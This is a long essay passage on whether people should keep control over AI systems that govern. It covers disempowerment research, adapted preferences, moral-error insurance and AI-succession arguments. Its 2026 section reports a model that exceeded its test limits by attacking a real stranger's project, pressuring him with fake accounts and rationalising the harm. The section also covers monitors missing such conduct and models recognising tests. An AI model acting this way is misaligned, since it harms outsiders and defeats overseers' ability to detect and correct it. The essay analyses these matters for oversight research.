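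### What chatbot users approve of

*Who's in Charge?*, by Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, gives some evidence of how satisfied people are when they let an AI judge for them. It treats people as *situationally disempowered* to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments are inauthentic, or their actions don't fit their values. For example, someone may be deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI might convince them that the forest is only scrubland, pressure them into caring less about it than they really do, or write a public comment for them that misstates their position.

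Researchers can seldom tell from a chat transcript what a user really values, so Sharma and colleagues mainly measured the *potential* for such distortion. They counted the potential as severe when, for example, an AI confirmed a delusion or a user handed over decisions in many areas of life. They sampled 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. Claude models rated the conversations on a four-level scale, and in a validation test more than 95% of the ratings were within one level of a human's.

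Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. For distorted actions, it was about 1 in 6,000, according to BOOM's *Anthropic Paper Flags 'Disempowerment' Risks in Real-World AI Chats*. With moderate cases included, the rate was about 8% in conversations about relationships and lifestyle but below 1% in those about software. Signs that distortion had actually occurred appeared in 0.048% of conversations for beliefs, 0.018% for actions and none for value judgments. These are probably underestimates, because people who regret taking an AI's advice may never go back and tell it.

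Sharma and colleagues looked for a trend in more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. The share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose over the year, most sharply around June 2025. They can't say why, but people may have become more willing to confide in Claude, for instance, or more vulnerable people may have started leaving ratings.

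Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion, and to those in which they seemed to have adopted a false belief. Ratings were well below average only when there were signs of distorted actions or value judgments, and those signs often included regret. So users' approval seems to have depended on whether they noticed that something had gone wrong. But each rating covers a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful answer. Sharma and colleagues also acknowledge that people may have a robust desire to defer.

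Even perfect data on single conversations wouldn't show whether a society had lost power. The study doesn't follow users across conversations or observe their political participation, and it covers only one company's product. Its definition of empowerment also doesn't require political power. Sharma and colleagues say people can be empowered in any situation, including prison, if they understand it and act on their own values. Everyone in version two could meet that standard and still have no say over the health budget. Citizens who let chatbots write all their love letters, meanwhile, could still vote out their government.

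### The happy slave

Krook (2025) argues in *When Autonomy Breaks* that people could lose their autonomy to an AI that acts in their best interests. As AI becomes better than people at making decisions, choosing for oneself will mean accepting a worse life, so people will hand over one decision after another and lose the skills they would need to take them back. Krook compares the result to a conservatorship, in which a court appoints a guardian to run someone's life, and to the "happy slave" whom defenders of American slavery liked to describe.

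Krook assumes that no reward can make up for the loss of autonomy, which is hard to accept as a general rule. He cites a study of insurance claims in which Waymo's self-driving cars had 92% fewer claims for bodily injury than human drivers, and many people would give up driving for that. He replies that such a car might refuse to take someone to a friend's birthday party in heavy rain. That is a good reason to want a car that follows instructions, but it doesn't show that safety is never worth giving up some freedom for.

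Krook's examples also don't involve contented people. He quotes the abolitionist Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery and wrote that slaves sing most when they are most unhappy. Douglass was correcting observers who mistook misery for happiness, but this doesn't show that people who really are content must be deceiving themselves. Krook's main example of a conservatorship is the singer Britney Spears, who told a judge in 2021, after 13 years under one, that she wanted her life back. If Krook is right that nobody without freedom can be truly happy, the future he warns about would make people miserable, and there would be no puzzle about contentment.

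The most useful part of his argument concerns the loss of skills. He cites a survey of 319 people who use generative AI at work, in which those with more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking. The survey relies on self-reports and doesn't show that people have lost any ability. But if people did lose the ability to judge how a country should be run, their approval of their AI government would be weaker evidence, even if it were sincere.

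### Ways to check whether contentment can be trusted

One precaution is to record what people want before anything changes. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, most Americans accepted some role for AI in forecasting the weather and developing medicines. But about two thirds said it should play no role in judging whether two people could fall in love, and nearly three quarters said the same about advising people on their faith in God. If their grandchildren let AI do both, we could tell from the old answers that attitudes had changed, but not whether the grandchildren had adapted to a loss or discovered that their grandparents were wrong.

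People are also poor judges of lives they haven't lived. For example, those who become disabled often report being much happier than other people expect. The experience-machine studies also found that many people favour whatever they already have, so a survey taken today would be biased towards human rule.

Asking people who have lived under both arrangements avoids some of these problems, but only if some have moved in each direction. Suppose 1,000 people move from a country run by humans to one run by AI, and another 1,000 move the other way. If 80% of each group prefer the country they live in now, they may have got used to it. If 80% of those who moved to the AI-run country prefer it, and 70% of those who left it want to go back, habit can't be the whole explanation. Even then, people who choose to emigrate may differ from those who stay, so a fairer trial would randomly assign whole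 towns to one arrangement or the other.

Another check is whether people still approve of AI rule once they are fully informed. Researchers could give a random half of the population the best case against it and compare the two halves a month later. If approval is 80% in that half and 85% in the other, most people's approval probably doesn't depend on ignorance. If it falls to 40% but returns to 85% once people hear the reply, they may be agreeing with whoever spoke last. Somebody also has to choose the information, and in version two the AI systems would probably choose it. People would need sources that the systems didn't control, which would be much easier to set up before the handover.

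### Whose preferences have adapted?

Anyone who overrules contented people because their preferences have adapted is deciding for them, against their wishes and for their own good, which is what critics of benevolent AI rule object to. The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes raises a similar worry about disability. Many disabled people say they value their lives as they are, and if others can dismiss this as adaptation, they can dismiss almost anything a disadvantaged group says about itself.

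Nussbaum expects this criticism and rejects two extreme views. What she calls subjective welfarism gives all existing preferences equal weight, so Jayamma's unequal wage would stay as it is because she accepts it. Platonism gives no weight to what people want. Nussbaum starts from an independent argument about what people need and gives their desires a limited supporting role. She also wants governments to guarantee opportunities without requiring people to use them.

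Her approach removes much of the conflict between respecting contented people and caring about what they may have lost. This is because people can have the power to dismiss their AI government without using it, as in Pettit's virtual control, and not missing that power isn't in itself a reason to refuse it.

Attachment to human control could be an adapted preference too. No one has lived under a wise and incorruptible AI or had the option to, so people may have learned to love the only kind of government available. All four processes could have played a part. People may have resigned themselves to bad politicians, they have never seen the alternative, and schools teach children to be proud of their constitutions, which suits officeholders. Some people have thought hard about self-government and still value it. Elster also describes *counteradaptive* preferences, in which people want something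 because they can't have it. So even if people in version two longed for self-government, that wouldn't prove it was good for them.

The same tests apply to this attachment. It should last after people learn how rarely a single vote decides anything, and after they have lived for some years under a good AI government. Version one would let people find out whether it does, because those who still wanted human rule after trying AI government could have it back. People in version two can't test their contentment in the same way.

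## Human control as insurance against moral error

Some people would keep the power to dismiss an AI government even if they saw no value in self-government itself. They think some of the values people hold today are probably seriously wrong. Societies corrected earlier moral errors because some of their members could object and had enough power to change things. An AI ruler with today's values permanently built in, or with worse ones, could prevent further corrections.

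On this view, human control is like fire insurance: it is worth having even if serious moral error is unlikely, provided its drawbacks are not too great. If there were no risk of such error, human control would have no value as insurance.

### Why some of today's values are probably wrong

In *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe* (2015), the philosopher Evan Williams gives two reasons to think that our society is unknowingly doing something terrible. He means serious wrongs that happen on a huge scale and involve much of society, as slavery did. One reason is that almost every past society committed such wrongs while thinking well of itself, so it would be a remarkable coincidence if ours were the first generation to get everything right. The Romans, for example, were proud of having given up human sacrifice, yet they kept slaves and crucified people.

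His other reason is that a society can go wrong in many ways. It might be mistaken about animals, prisons, foreign poverty or what it owes to later generations. Someone who is 95% sure, on each of 15 independent issues, that current practice is not a catastrophe should be only 46% sure that none of the 15 practices is a catastrophe (0.95¹⁵ ≈ 0.46).

That figure depends on the issues being independent. If a single underlying mistake would make all 15 practices wrong, the chance that anything is wrong is only 5%. If no two of the practices could be wrong at once, it is 75%. Williams points out that many possible errors exclude each other, since a country can't punish the same criminals both too harshly and too leniently. But errors about different issues may well share a cause, so the true figure is hard to estimate, though even a 5% chance is a lot for something comparable to slavery.

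Williams assumes that there are moral facts to be wrong about. Someone who rejects this can still accept that people hold values they would give up if they knew more or thought harder.

Being cautious about each issue won't solve the problem, because a society can often err in either direction. A country may fight too many foreign wars, or it may fail to fight wars that would rescue people from tyrants. Williams therefore recommends preparing for errors that nobody has identified yet. A society has to be able to recognise what it is doing wrong and then stop.

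### How people have corrected moral errors

Mill thought people's great strength was that they could correct their mistakes through discussion and experience. Experience isn't enough, because people have to argue about what it shows. In *On Liberty* he gives the example of Marcus Aurelius, whom he considered one of the best and wisest rulers in history, but who authorised the persecution of Christians. If Mill is right about him, an intelligent ruler of good character can still make a terrible error.

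In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), the philosopher Karl Popper argued that people should ask how to organise institutions so that bad or incompetent rulers can't do too much damage, rather than asking, as Plato did, who should rule. For Popper, the point of democracy is that people can get rid of a government without bloodshed. This defence of elections doesn't depend on voters being wise, so it holds even if an AI would have the moral competence that Dahl doubted any guardians had. However, voters could also use this power to remove a good ruler.

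British abolition is the standard example of people correcting a moral error. *Antislavery in What We Owe the Future* (Wyman-McCarthy, 2023) describes how, for most of the eighteenth century, most Britons who thought about the slave trade at all took it to be an unalterable fact. In the late 1780s a small group of activists in London began a campaign that spread unexpectedly fast. Parliament outlawed the trade in 1807 and slavery in most of the empire in 1833. The campaigners were able to publish, petition and lobby, and Parliament had the power to act.

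The philosopher William MacAskill emphasises such campaigners in his book *What We Owe the Future* (2022). Crooked Timber's *On What We Owe the Future, Part 2 (some polemic)* (2022) objects that he singles out the early abolitionist Benjamin Lay but never mentions Toussaint Louverture, who led the revolution in Haiti, or Abraham Lincoln. On this account, revolution, war and payments to slaveowners helped end slavery, alongside moral argument. If that is right, the case for human control is stronger, because people who could argue but had no votes, money or armies might never have ended slavery. An AI ruler that only allowed free discussion might therefore leave people unable to correct a similar moral error.

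MacAskill also thinks that abolition might not have happened without the early campaigners. In an interview with the Dwarkesh Podcast, he counts it, along with feminism and democracy, among the gains that people could have lost, though he denies that moral progress is just a random walk. If it were, people who could change their values would be as likely to lose good ones as bad ones, so the ability to change them would be no protection. But even if he is right that it isn't, control gives people only a chance of correcting an error, and the correction can take a long time. British campaigners took about twenty years to stop the slave trade and another 26 to end slavery itself.

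### How an AI could end the process

In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill describes how someone could make a set of values permanent. A government that dominated the world could train an AI to enforce a constitution and put it in charge of the police and army. It could store copies of the AI in many places and periodically reload the original to check that the working versions hadn't drifted. He compares this to calling up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution, instead of asking the Supreme Court.

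Values have also changed because children don't simply adopt their parents' views. MacAskill cites the physicist Max Planck's idea that science advances as older scientists die, and suggests that moral progress may work the same way. If people could choose the preferences of the next generation, they might entrench whatever morality was popular at the time. This could happen without a dictator, but a dictator with that power wouldn't need to spy on his subjects, because they would all support him.

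In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson doubts that one AI would suddenly outgrow everything else, and says that even a power that ruled the Earth would face competition from aliens in roughly a billion years. That is a fair objection to the word "forever", but an error can do enormous harm in far less time.

### What keeping control is worth

A simple formula shows what the argument depends on:

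value of keeping control = p·c·L − h·M − K

Here p is the chance that the AI's values are seriously wrong, c is the chance that people notice and correct this, and L is the loss they then avoid. For the downsides of human control, h is the chance that people wrongly override a good AI, M is the resulting loss, and K is the ongoing loss from slower or worse decisions.

Suppose p = 0.05, c = 0.4, L = 100, h = 0.1, M = 5 and K = 1. Control then prevents an expected loss of 2 and causes an expected loss of 1.5, for a net benefit of 0.5. If p is 0.02, control prevents an expected loss of 0.8, and its net benefit is −0.7. It breaks even at p = 0.0375. The table varies p, c and L and keeps h, M and K fixed.

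| Situation | p | c | L | Value of keeping control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.05 | 0.4 | 100 | +0.5 |
| More trustworthy AI | 0.02 | 0.4 | 100 | −0.7 |
| Errors that people seldom notice | 0.05 | 0.1 | 100 | −1.0 |
| More trustworthy AI, but errors would do ten times the damage | 0.02 | 0.4 | 1,000 | +6.5 |
| AI with today's values built in | 0.54 | 0.05 | 100 | +1.2 |
| Stewardship case | 0 | any | 100 | −1.5 |

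The figures are invented, but they show that Williams's argument affects both p and c. If an AI had exactly today's values, p could be as high as 0.54, by his calculation with 15 issues. But people would share the AI's errors, so they would rarely notice them, and c would be very low. People are more likely to notice errors that only the AI makes.

In the third row, control is worth less because it seldom works. The AI is just as likely to have bad values as in the starting case, so a negative figure of this kind doesn't show that people should trust it. They would do better to find ways of noticing its errors, or not to put it in power at all. The formula covers only whether people should be able to overrule an AI, on the assumption that it will govern.

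The last row shows how this argument differs from most of the others for human control. In the stewardship case there is nothing to insure against, so version two is slightly better than version one. On this argument, losing control is a risk and not a harm in itself. The risk shrinks as an AI earns people's trust, and below some level avoiding it no longer justifies what people give up to do so.

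### What irreversibility adds

People who keep control can still give it up later, but a permanent handover can't be reversed, so it is worth waiting if they expect to learn more. Economists call the benefit of keeping a choice open *option value*.

Suppose p is 0.02, so that keeping control for the next century would be worth −0.7. Suppose also that a ten-year trial would show whether the AI is sound or risky. There is an 80% chance that it is sound, with p = 0, and a 20% chance that it is risky, with p = 0.1. If the gains and losses from keeping control are spread evenly over the century, keeping it during the trial is worth −0.07. If the AI proves sound, people give up control after the trial. If it proves risky, they keep control for the other ninety years, which is worth 2.25. The whole plan is worth 0.2 × 2.25 − 0.07 = 0.38, whereas giving up control immediately is worth 0. So it can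 make sense to keep control for now even if keeping it permanently would be a mistake.

But if a risky AI would behave just like a sound one for ten years, people would learn nothing from the trial and be 0.07 worse off.

Waiting can also cause irreversible losses, since people whom an AI government would have saved may die. But people in version one don't have to wait for the benefits, because the AI systems already govern. They only need to keep the arrangement revocable, for instance by training enough people to run the courts, which should be much less of a burden than having a human approve every decision.

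Williams gives the Corwin Amendment as an example of what a country should avoid. The US Congress passed it in 1861, hoping to prevent the Civil War. It would have stopped the federal government from abolishing slavery and blocked any later amendment on the subject, but it was never ratified. Williams argues that even people who supported slavery should have opposed the amendment, because they might have been wrong.

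### Evidence on p and c from 2026

In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, set Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in which it had to retrieve a piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had left internet access on, and the model ran without its usual safeguards. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to pressure him into accepting it. The attack failed, and AISI knows of no resulting harm.

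Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the incident in simulation for AISI. They edited the model's summary of its earlier work, adding up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the software's maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. The more they added, the more often Mythos 5 answered, when asked separately, that an attack would harm a real person. But it continued the attack in every run, even with all 16 additions. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

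Mythos 5 often justified the attack by claiming that the maintainer was simulated. It cited, for example, a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant in his project, though many human programmers use such files. In every clearly invalid justification that Järviniemi and colleagues found, the model reached the conclusion that allowed it to carry on. They call this motivated reasoning and suspect that training rewarded the model for completing tasks.

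They also ran eight models through 100 invented scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%, while two models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5, never did. These percentages aren't estimates of p, because a hacking exercise is very different from running a country. Misconduct in one setting also doesn't imply misconduct in another. In April, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) had tested whether four leading models would sabotage AI safety research and found no confirmed case. The difference between what Mythos 5 answered and what it did matters most for p. An AI could give excellent answers about ethics and still govern badly, so people can't establish that p is low just by asking it questions.

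Some evidence suggests that AI systems are becoming more trustworthy. The newer Claude models attacked far less often than Mythos 5, and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) found that biased reasoning had decreased over time across the company's released models. But newer models aren't always safer. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra attacked more often than earlier OpenAI models.

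The newer Claude models were also much more likely to suspect that someone was testing their alignment, meaning whether they behave as their developers intend. Opus 5.5 made no attempt to deliver malicious code in 300 runs. If the runs were independent and the model acted the same way outside tests, we could be 95% confident that it would make such an attempt in less than about 1% of runs. But each scenario was run three times, so the runs may not be independent, and Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell how much of the improvement came from the model recognising the test.

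As for c, the July incident is moderately encouraging. The activity began on 25 July, according to a passage from AISI's technical paper quoted by the programmer Simon Willison. AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers three days later, on 28 July, and contained the problem in about an hour, according to UK AISI's *Incident Report*. But stopping a test is much easier than replacing a government, and this test ran on AISI's own computers.

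Anthropic's search of its own tests is less encouraging. The company looked through about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems, but it missed a fourth, from January, until August. Järviniemi and colleagues add that Anthropic's monitor would probably not have flagged what Mythos 5 did in one of the incidents, because the model's reasoning made its actions look acceptable. Motivated reasoning can therefore lower c as well as raise p.

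*Loss of Oversight*, by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, draws on interviews with 25 experts and concludes that current oversight depends on conditions that are likely to weaken unless developers act. For example, inspectors can now read much of a model's reasoning as text, but later models may reason in a form people can't read. UK AISI's summary of the research, *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, says that existing methods largely work for today's systems but that some loss of oversight could go unnoticed. A fall in p and a fall in c would each make control less valuable, but only one of those changes would be good.

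### Whether people with control would do better

People can lock in bad values themselves. The Corwin Amendment was an attempt to do so, and the human dictator who designs his own supporters would be doing the same. MacAskill expects uncertainty about how good the future will be, measured as variance, to fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or an AI takeover. In the starting case, keeping control is worth only 0.5, and that value would be canceled if control also gave people a 0.5% chance of locking in something as bad as L.

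The insurance argument supports keeping values open to revision, which isn't the same as keeping people in charge. It could even support limits on which decisions people may make permanent. Williams favours sunset clauses, under which a law lapses unless people who have lived with it choose to renew it. But stronger protection has dangers. Hanson notes that MacAskill wants a central power able to halt changes in values for a while, and a power strong enough to do that might also be strong enough to impose its own values.

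AI might also speed up moral progress. Williams thinks finding our errors sooner would justify sacrifices on the scale of a war. An AI good at ethics and science might find them in years instead of centuries. If such an AI had a 50% chance of correcting each of its own serious errors without help, human corrections would be worth half as much, and the value of control in the starting case would fall from +0.5 to −0.5.

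But such an AI would have to examine its own values honestly, and Mythos 5 shows how a model's reasoning can favour whatever it is already doing. People could also get much of the benefit by taking an AI's moral arguments as advice and making the final decision themselves.

An AI's advice would work badly when people most needed it. In 1750, most Britons might have thought an AI that called for an end to the slave trade had absurd values, and might have switched it off. An AI that is morally ahead of the public can look just like one whose values have gone wrong. People are then especially likely to override it, and the loss is far greater than the 5 in the example. This may be the best reason to doubt that human control is good insurance, because any society confident enough to correct an AI might still be wrong.

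However, people who live under a policy may know things about it that no ruler does. Williams criticises the Americans who wrote Prohibition into the Constitution in 1919, because that made it hard for later politicians, who would have seen its effects at first hand, to repeal it. An AI ruler could consult everyone, but people may not report a problem if they expect nobody to act on it, and they often discover what they want only by making choices.

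A ruler can also have the information and ignore it. Olaudah Equiano, who had been enslaved, published an account of his life in 1789, and the British Parliament took another 18 years to abolish the slave trade. An account like his would be enough to persuade an AI with good values, but he would need allies with the power to overrule an AI with bad ones.

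## Whether ceding influence to AI is like making way for the next generation

People who keep control as insurance won't keep it for long themselves. They will die, and their grandchildren will govern by values that they might have disliked. Modern Britain would probably appal a Victorian bishop, yet few people think it was a catastrophe that his generation couldn't stop it from changing. Some writers on AI think a peaceful loss of influence to AI systems would be no worse. Their argument goes roughly like this:

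1. Every generation loses its influence to successors with different values.
2. This isn't a catastrophe.
3. Losing influence to AI systems, gradually and peacefully, would be similar in every way that matters.
4. So it wouldn't be a catastrophe either.

### Mind children

The roboticist Hans Moravec gave the comparison its usual name in his book *Mind Children* (1988). In a passage reproduced on organism.earth, he imagined the human race "swept away by the tide of cultural change, usurped by its own artificial progeny", and he looked forward to it. He thought culture was overtaking DNA as the way people pass on what they have learned, and that machines would one day carry culture on without people. When an interviewer suggested in 1995 that this would be humanity's demise, Moravec answered, "The robots will be a continuation of us," according to Elon University's archive of predictions.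 The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum thought the book was as dangerous as *Mein Kampf*, according to Platt's *Superhumanism*.

Moravec didn't always treat the machines like children. *The Age of Robots* describes a future in which taxes on robot-run companies support everyone from birth, and people can vote but robots can't. He has "few qualms" about keeping even superior machines in "disenfranchised bondage", because designers can build a robot to enjoy serving. *Robots Inherit Human Minds* (Moravec, 1994) places the succession in space, where former companies and former humans redesign themselves without restriction. Moravec expects them to consume many people who leave Earth too late to compete. Most parents don't expect either relationship with their children.

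In *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (Quillette, 2023), Robin Hanson calls future AI systems "literally our descendants". He uses "genes" to mean whatever codes for the behaviour of a person and their descendants, and he thinks most of these have been in culture for at least ten thousand years. He argues that people are now giving AI systems tendencies towards friendship, laughter, law and democracy, and that these systems will pass them on to the ones they build. Hanson concludes that fighting AI systems because they seem strange would be an evolutionary mistake, since natural selection favours those who favour their descendants.

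But natural selection is a poor guide to what people should want. It also works against people who use contraception, and they aren't making a mistake. Inheriting something people made doesn't make a thing their child either. *2012 Robin Hanson comment on “Intelligence Explosion”* reprints an earlier statement of Hanson's view and replies that a computer virus could be called a descendant too. Hanson has to show that AI systems resemble descendants in the ways that matter.

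*Matthew Barnett's Shortform* relies less on kinship. Barnett says he would happily grant AI systems "some control of the future", as he would human children who don't share his exact values. He expects that even AI systems with different values will probably be conscious and understand human moral concepts, so he thinks preferring human values to theirs is largely arbitrary. He defends only a peaceful and lawful change, and he expects people to keep living well because they and AI systems could both gain from trade.

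### Values that change anyway

People tolerate their children's strange opinions partly because the children are so like them in other ways. Children, too, feel pain, get lonely, fall in love and spend years learning from adults. In *Tales from the Drift Wars*, Lantz recounts that someone suggested to Hanson that core values such as happiness have stayed much the same because people are a particular kind of biological creature. Hanson answered that anthropology shows how malleable human values are. Both could be right, since values can vary a great deal and still stay within limits.

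AI systems have a kind of upbringing, because developers train them on human writing. But in the essay series *Otherness and Control in the Age of AGI*, Carlsmith says he thinks Hanson moves too quickly from AI systems fitting into the human economy to their having roughly human values. Mythos 5 is a small example of the difference, because it could answer that its attack would harm a real person and still carry on.

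Hanson makes a better argument in *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future*, that human descendants were never going to share our values either. He thinks cultures have changed roughly as fast as technology and the economy, and he expects those to change more than 50 times faster within the next century or so. At that rate, a fifty-year adult life would include as much cultural change as 2,500 years at today's pace. People would have to live alongside humans more powerful than themselves and about as foreign to them as we would be to Socrates.

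Carlsmith replies that if Hanson is right about this, we have reason to worry about future humans too. Hanson asks whether we are glad that the ancient Greeks didn't make us more Greek. We are, but creatures who wanted to maximise suffering would be equally glad that nobody had given them kinder values. Carlsmith suggests asking whether the Greeks themselves would be glad once they had heard our reasons. Aristotle defended slavery, but if good arguments could have changed his mind, preventing its abolition would have been a mistake by his own standards.

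This test helps to explain why generational change isn't usually a catastrophe. People expect their grandchildren to share much of what they care about, and to have reasons for some of the differences. If parents learned that all their descendants would become torturers, they wouldn't accept it as a normal difference between generations.

Carlsmith is still uneasy about controlling the values of future beings, human or artificial, but he distinguishes choosing whom to create from brainwashing someone who already exists. Suppose a boulder is rolling towards a button that will create Sally, who cares only about making paperclips, and someone diverts it towards a button that will create Bill, who has moral principles. Nobody has brainwashed Sally, because she never existed. AI developers have far more power than parents to make choices of this kind. One reply to Barnett, on *A reflection on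 the posts I have written*, is therefore that even if succession is acceptable, people should first study which traits would make AI systems good successors.

### Dependence, consent and death

Generations also take turns depending on one another. A thirty-year-old voting on pensions will be seventy in forty years, so she has a selfish reason to treat old people well, in addition to any affection she feels for them. AI systems will never become human, so they would have to treat humans well out of affection or principle.

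Consent only partly separates the two cases. Parents usually choose to have children, whereas most people have no say in whether companies build AI. But people also have no say in whether others have children, who may one day outvote them. A comment on *Alignment and Succession* points out that people could lose power to AI without anyone violating their property rights. It does seem objectionable, however, for a few people to choose successors for everyone. Spinney (2026), in *Are ‘mind children’ the future of reproduction?*, describes a Silicon Valley dinner whose host reportedly told AI workers that theirs was the last generation that would need to think about having children biologically, because people could now upload their minds instead. The guests were entitled to make that choice only for themselves.

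The comparison is weakest when it comes to death. Old people lose their influence when they die, whether or not they hand it on, so their children take nothing they could have kept. AI systems would take influence from people who are still alive, and from their children and grandchildren, who would otherwise have inherited it.

If medicine let people live for a thousand years, parents would face a similar problem with their own children. Most of us would probably think the old should share power with the young, but not give it all up.

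Moravec (1989) himself didn't want to make way. In *After Life*, he finds it "disappointing" that "our artificial progeny" might upstage people who had hoped to spend a very long life exploring the universe. He suggests they join the machines, and imagines a robot surgeon who replaces a conscious patient's brain, layer by layer, with a computer simulation. But if the machines continued us just as children do, it is hard to see why joining them would matter so much, since even parents who envy their children don't usually need to become them.

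### Why people care that anyone comes after them

In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), the philosopher Samuel Scheffler asks how people would feel if they learned that no more children would ever be born, as in the film *Children of Men*. Although nobody alive would die any sooner, Scheffler expects that people would lose confidence in the value of much of what they do, such as looking for a cancer treatment that might take fifty years to develop. He concludes that people's sense that their lives are worthwhile depends on strangers who don't yet exist, in some ways more than on their own survival. The philosopher Agnes Callard puts this puzzle to Hanson in *Future Generations*, an episode of the podcast Minds Almost Meeting.

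Suppose AI systems carried on after the last person died. Cancer research would still lose its point, since there would be no patients. A mathematician might be fairly content, and a novelist might be too if the AI systems could care about her characters. So AI successors could replace human ones for some purposes, but only if they could value what people left them.

In the stewardship case, people go on having children, so most of what Scheffler describes would survive, except in public life. Someone who spends her career reforming the courts usually hopes that later reformers will build on her work, and in version two no human reformer could. This gives some people, though probably not everyone, a reason to care about human self-government after they die. Scheffler's claim is also a conjecture about how people would react, and they might get used to the change.

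### Two lessons from the aristocracy

Barnett also compares humanity to the aristocracy. In a January 2025 comment on the paper by Kulveit and colleagues, he noted that aristocrats lost influence because of the Industrial Revolution, but people generally don't think this was bad. Individual aristocrats didn't necessarily become worse off, and many other people gained. In an interview with Rob Wiblin, David Duvenaud, one of the paper's authors, uses the same history as a warning. English aristocrats owned the land, had the political connections and could see what was happening, but they mostly missed out on the new wealth, and kings who had once owned everything became figureheads.

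Both versions can be right. Barnett's shows that a group can lose its dominant position without its members' lives going badly. Duvenaud's shows that owning nearly everything doesn't guarantee that a group stays in charge, which is a good reason to doubt that human shareholders would control AI indefinitely. But neither shows that people would do as well as the English aristocrats did. Many French and Russian aristocrats died when their class lost its position.

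The descendants of English aristocrats also had an advantage that people might lack. Their families could marry industrialists and invest in railways, and today each descendant has one vote like everybody else. They lost a privilege but still have an equal share of power, whereas people in version two have none.

Suppose instead that every AI system and every person had one vote. With ten billion people and ten trillion AI systems, people would have about 0.1% of the votes. AI systems could also make a million copies of themselves before an election, which the aristocrats' rivals couldn't do. This weakens a reply Barnett could make, that the arrangement is fair because aristocrats also had to accept being outnumbered.

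In *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?*, Hanson (2023) expects people to do well as long as they own things other than AI. He argues that because AI systems are easy to copy, competition would keep their wages near subsistence, so people would lose little wealth if AI systems came to own themselves. Duvenaud worries about a later stage, when land or energy becomes scarce. If people receive 1% of an economy 1,000 times the size of today's, they have ten times today's income. But if land rents have also risen 1,000-fold, people who rent can afford only a hundredth as much land as before.

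A family that owned an acre would be safe only while others respected its property. Duvenaud imagines society might come to see the family as "criminally decadent", because its resources could instead run perhaps millions of virtual beings. He admits he has no conclusive argument that people would lose even a small guaranteed income.

### If AI systems have interests of their own

Those virtual beings might have a good case. If they can suffer and make plans, people need to justify both keeping so much for themselves and ruling over AI. In 2022 Sven Nyholm argued that the more robots resemble people, the more troubling it is, at least symbolically, to want complete control over them, since it is wrong to want complete control over another person. He added that controlling AI that people could regard as part of themselves might instead be a form of self-control, which is usually a virtue.

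The philosopher Daniela Vacek replied in 2023 that people need only considerable control over robots, and that such control over another person is sometimes acceptable, for example when one person is responsible for what the other does. Many employers are responsible for what their staff do, but the staff can resign. Moravec's robots would be unable to leave, and their designers would have made sure that they never wanted to.

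Even if people have no right to rule AI systems, it doesn't follow that AI systems should rule people. An impartial objection to ruling AI systems without giving them a say applies equally to version two, in which people have no say. An impartial view therefore supports sharing power, and Barnett himself speaks of granting AI systems "some" control.

Duvenaud would rather keep people in charge and let them decide what AI systems deserve. If people came to think that a future full of AI minds would be wonderful, they could create it. Wiblin objects that if some things are good whether or not anyone thinks so, or if AI systems' preferences also count, machines might do something good that no human would have endorsed. Another difficulty for Duvenaud's view is that an earl in 1800 could have argued in the same way that aristocrats should stay in charge and decide what everyone else deserved.

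If AI systems have no experiences, however, and nothing matters to them, a future that belonged only to them would be empty. Parents don't face this possibility when they have a child. In a comment on Econlib (2016) about a world of "ems", or computer emulations of human brains, Hanson compares human extinction to a fall in the total value of the future from 5.0 to 4.9, which he says is still a huge harm. On these figures, biological humans account for 2% of the total. But if the ems felt nothing, biological humans would account for all of it, and their extinction would reduce the total from 0.1 to 0.

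Hanson also mocks the idea that only creatures made of particular atoms can matter. Carlsmith says that the people most worried about AI generally agree with Hanson and would care about a suffering mind whatever it was made of, but they fear what AI systems would do with power. The reply to Hanson's 2012 comment adds that developers might be able to choose whether to build AI systems with experiences. AI systems that already exist may have a claim to a share of the future, but that doesn't mean people have to create more.

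### A tiny share of the universe

*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* argues that people could be safe and live very well but have almost none of the future's resources. If AI systems cared even slightly about humanity, they would look after it, because this would take very little of a superintelligence's resources. They would also have no reason to mistreat people the way farmers mistreat animals, because they would have no use for people. But matter is finite, and the essay predicts that AI systems will take nearly all of the about four billion galaxies within reach.

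Commenters disagree about whether people could count on even a small share of resources. One says that leaving the Earth enough sunlight would be like a billionaire giving up a couple of dollars, but that billionaires don't give everyone a couple of dollars. Another answers that people devote some of their effort to preserving endangered species, and that a similar fraction of AI systems' resources would be enough to preserve humanity.

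If humanity had only a small share, no human mind could grow to match the most powerful AI systems, and in the very distant future humanity would have to shrink or die out sooner. According to the essay, it would be better to delay AI, for 1,000 years if necessary, than to accept this. Such a delay would be terrible for anyone now alive whom AI could have cured.

Hardly anyone alive today has plans that require another galaxy. People who hope to live for trillions of years, or to expand their minds enormously, would be worse off if humanity had only a small share of the universe. But most of the loss concerns people who would have existed if humanity had had more room, and people who never exist can't be worse off.

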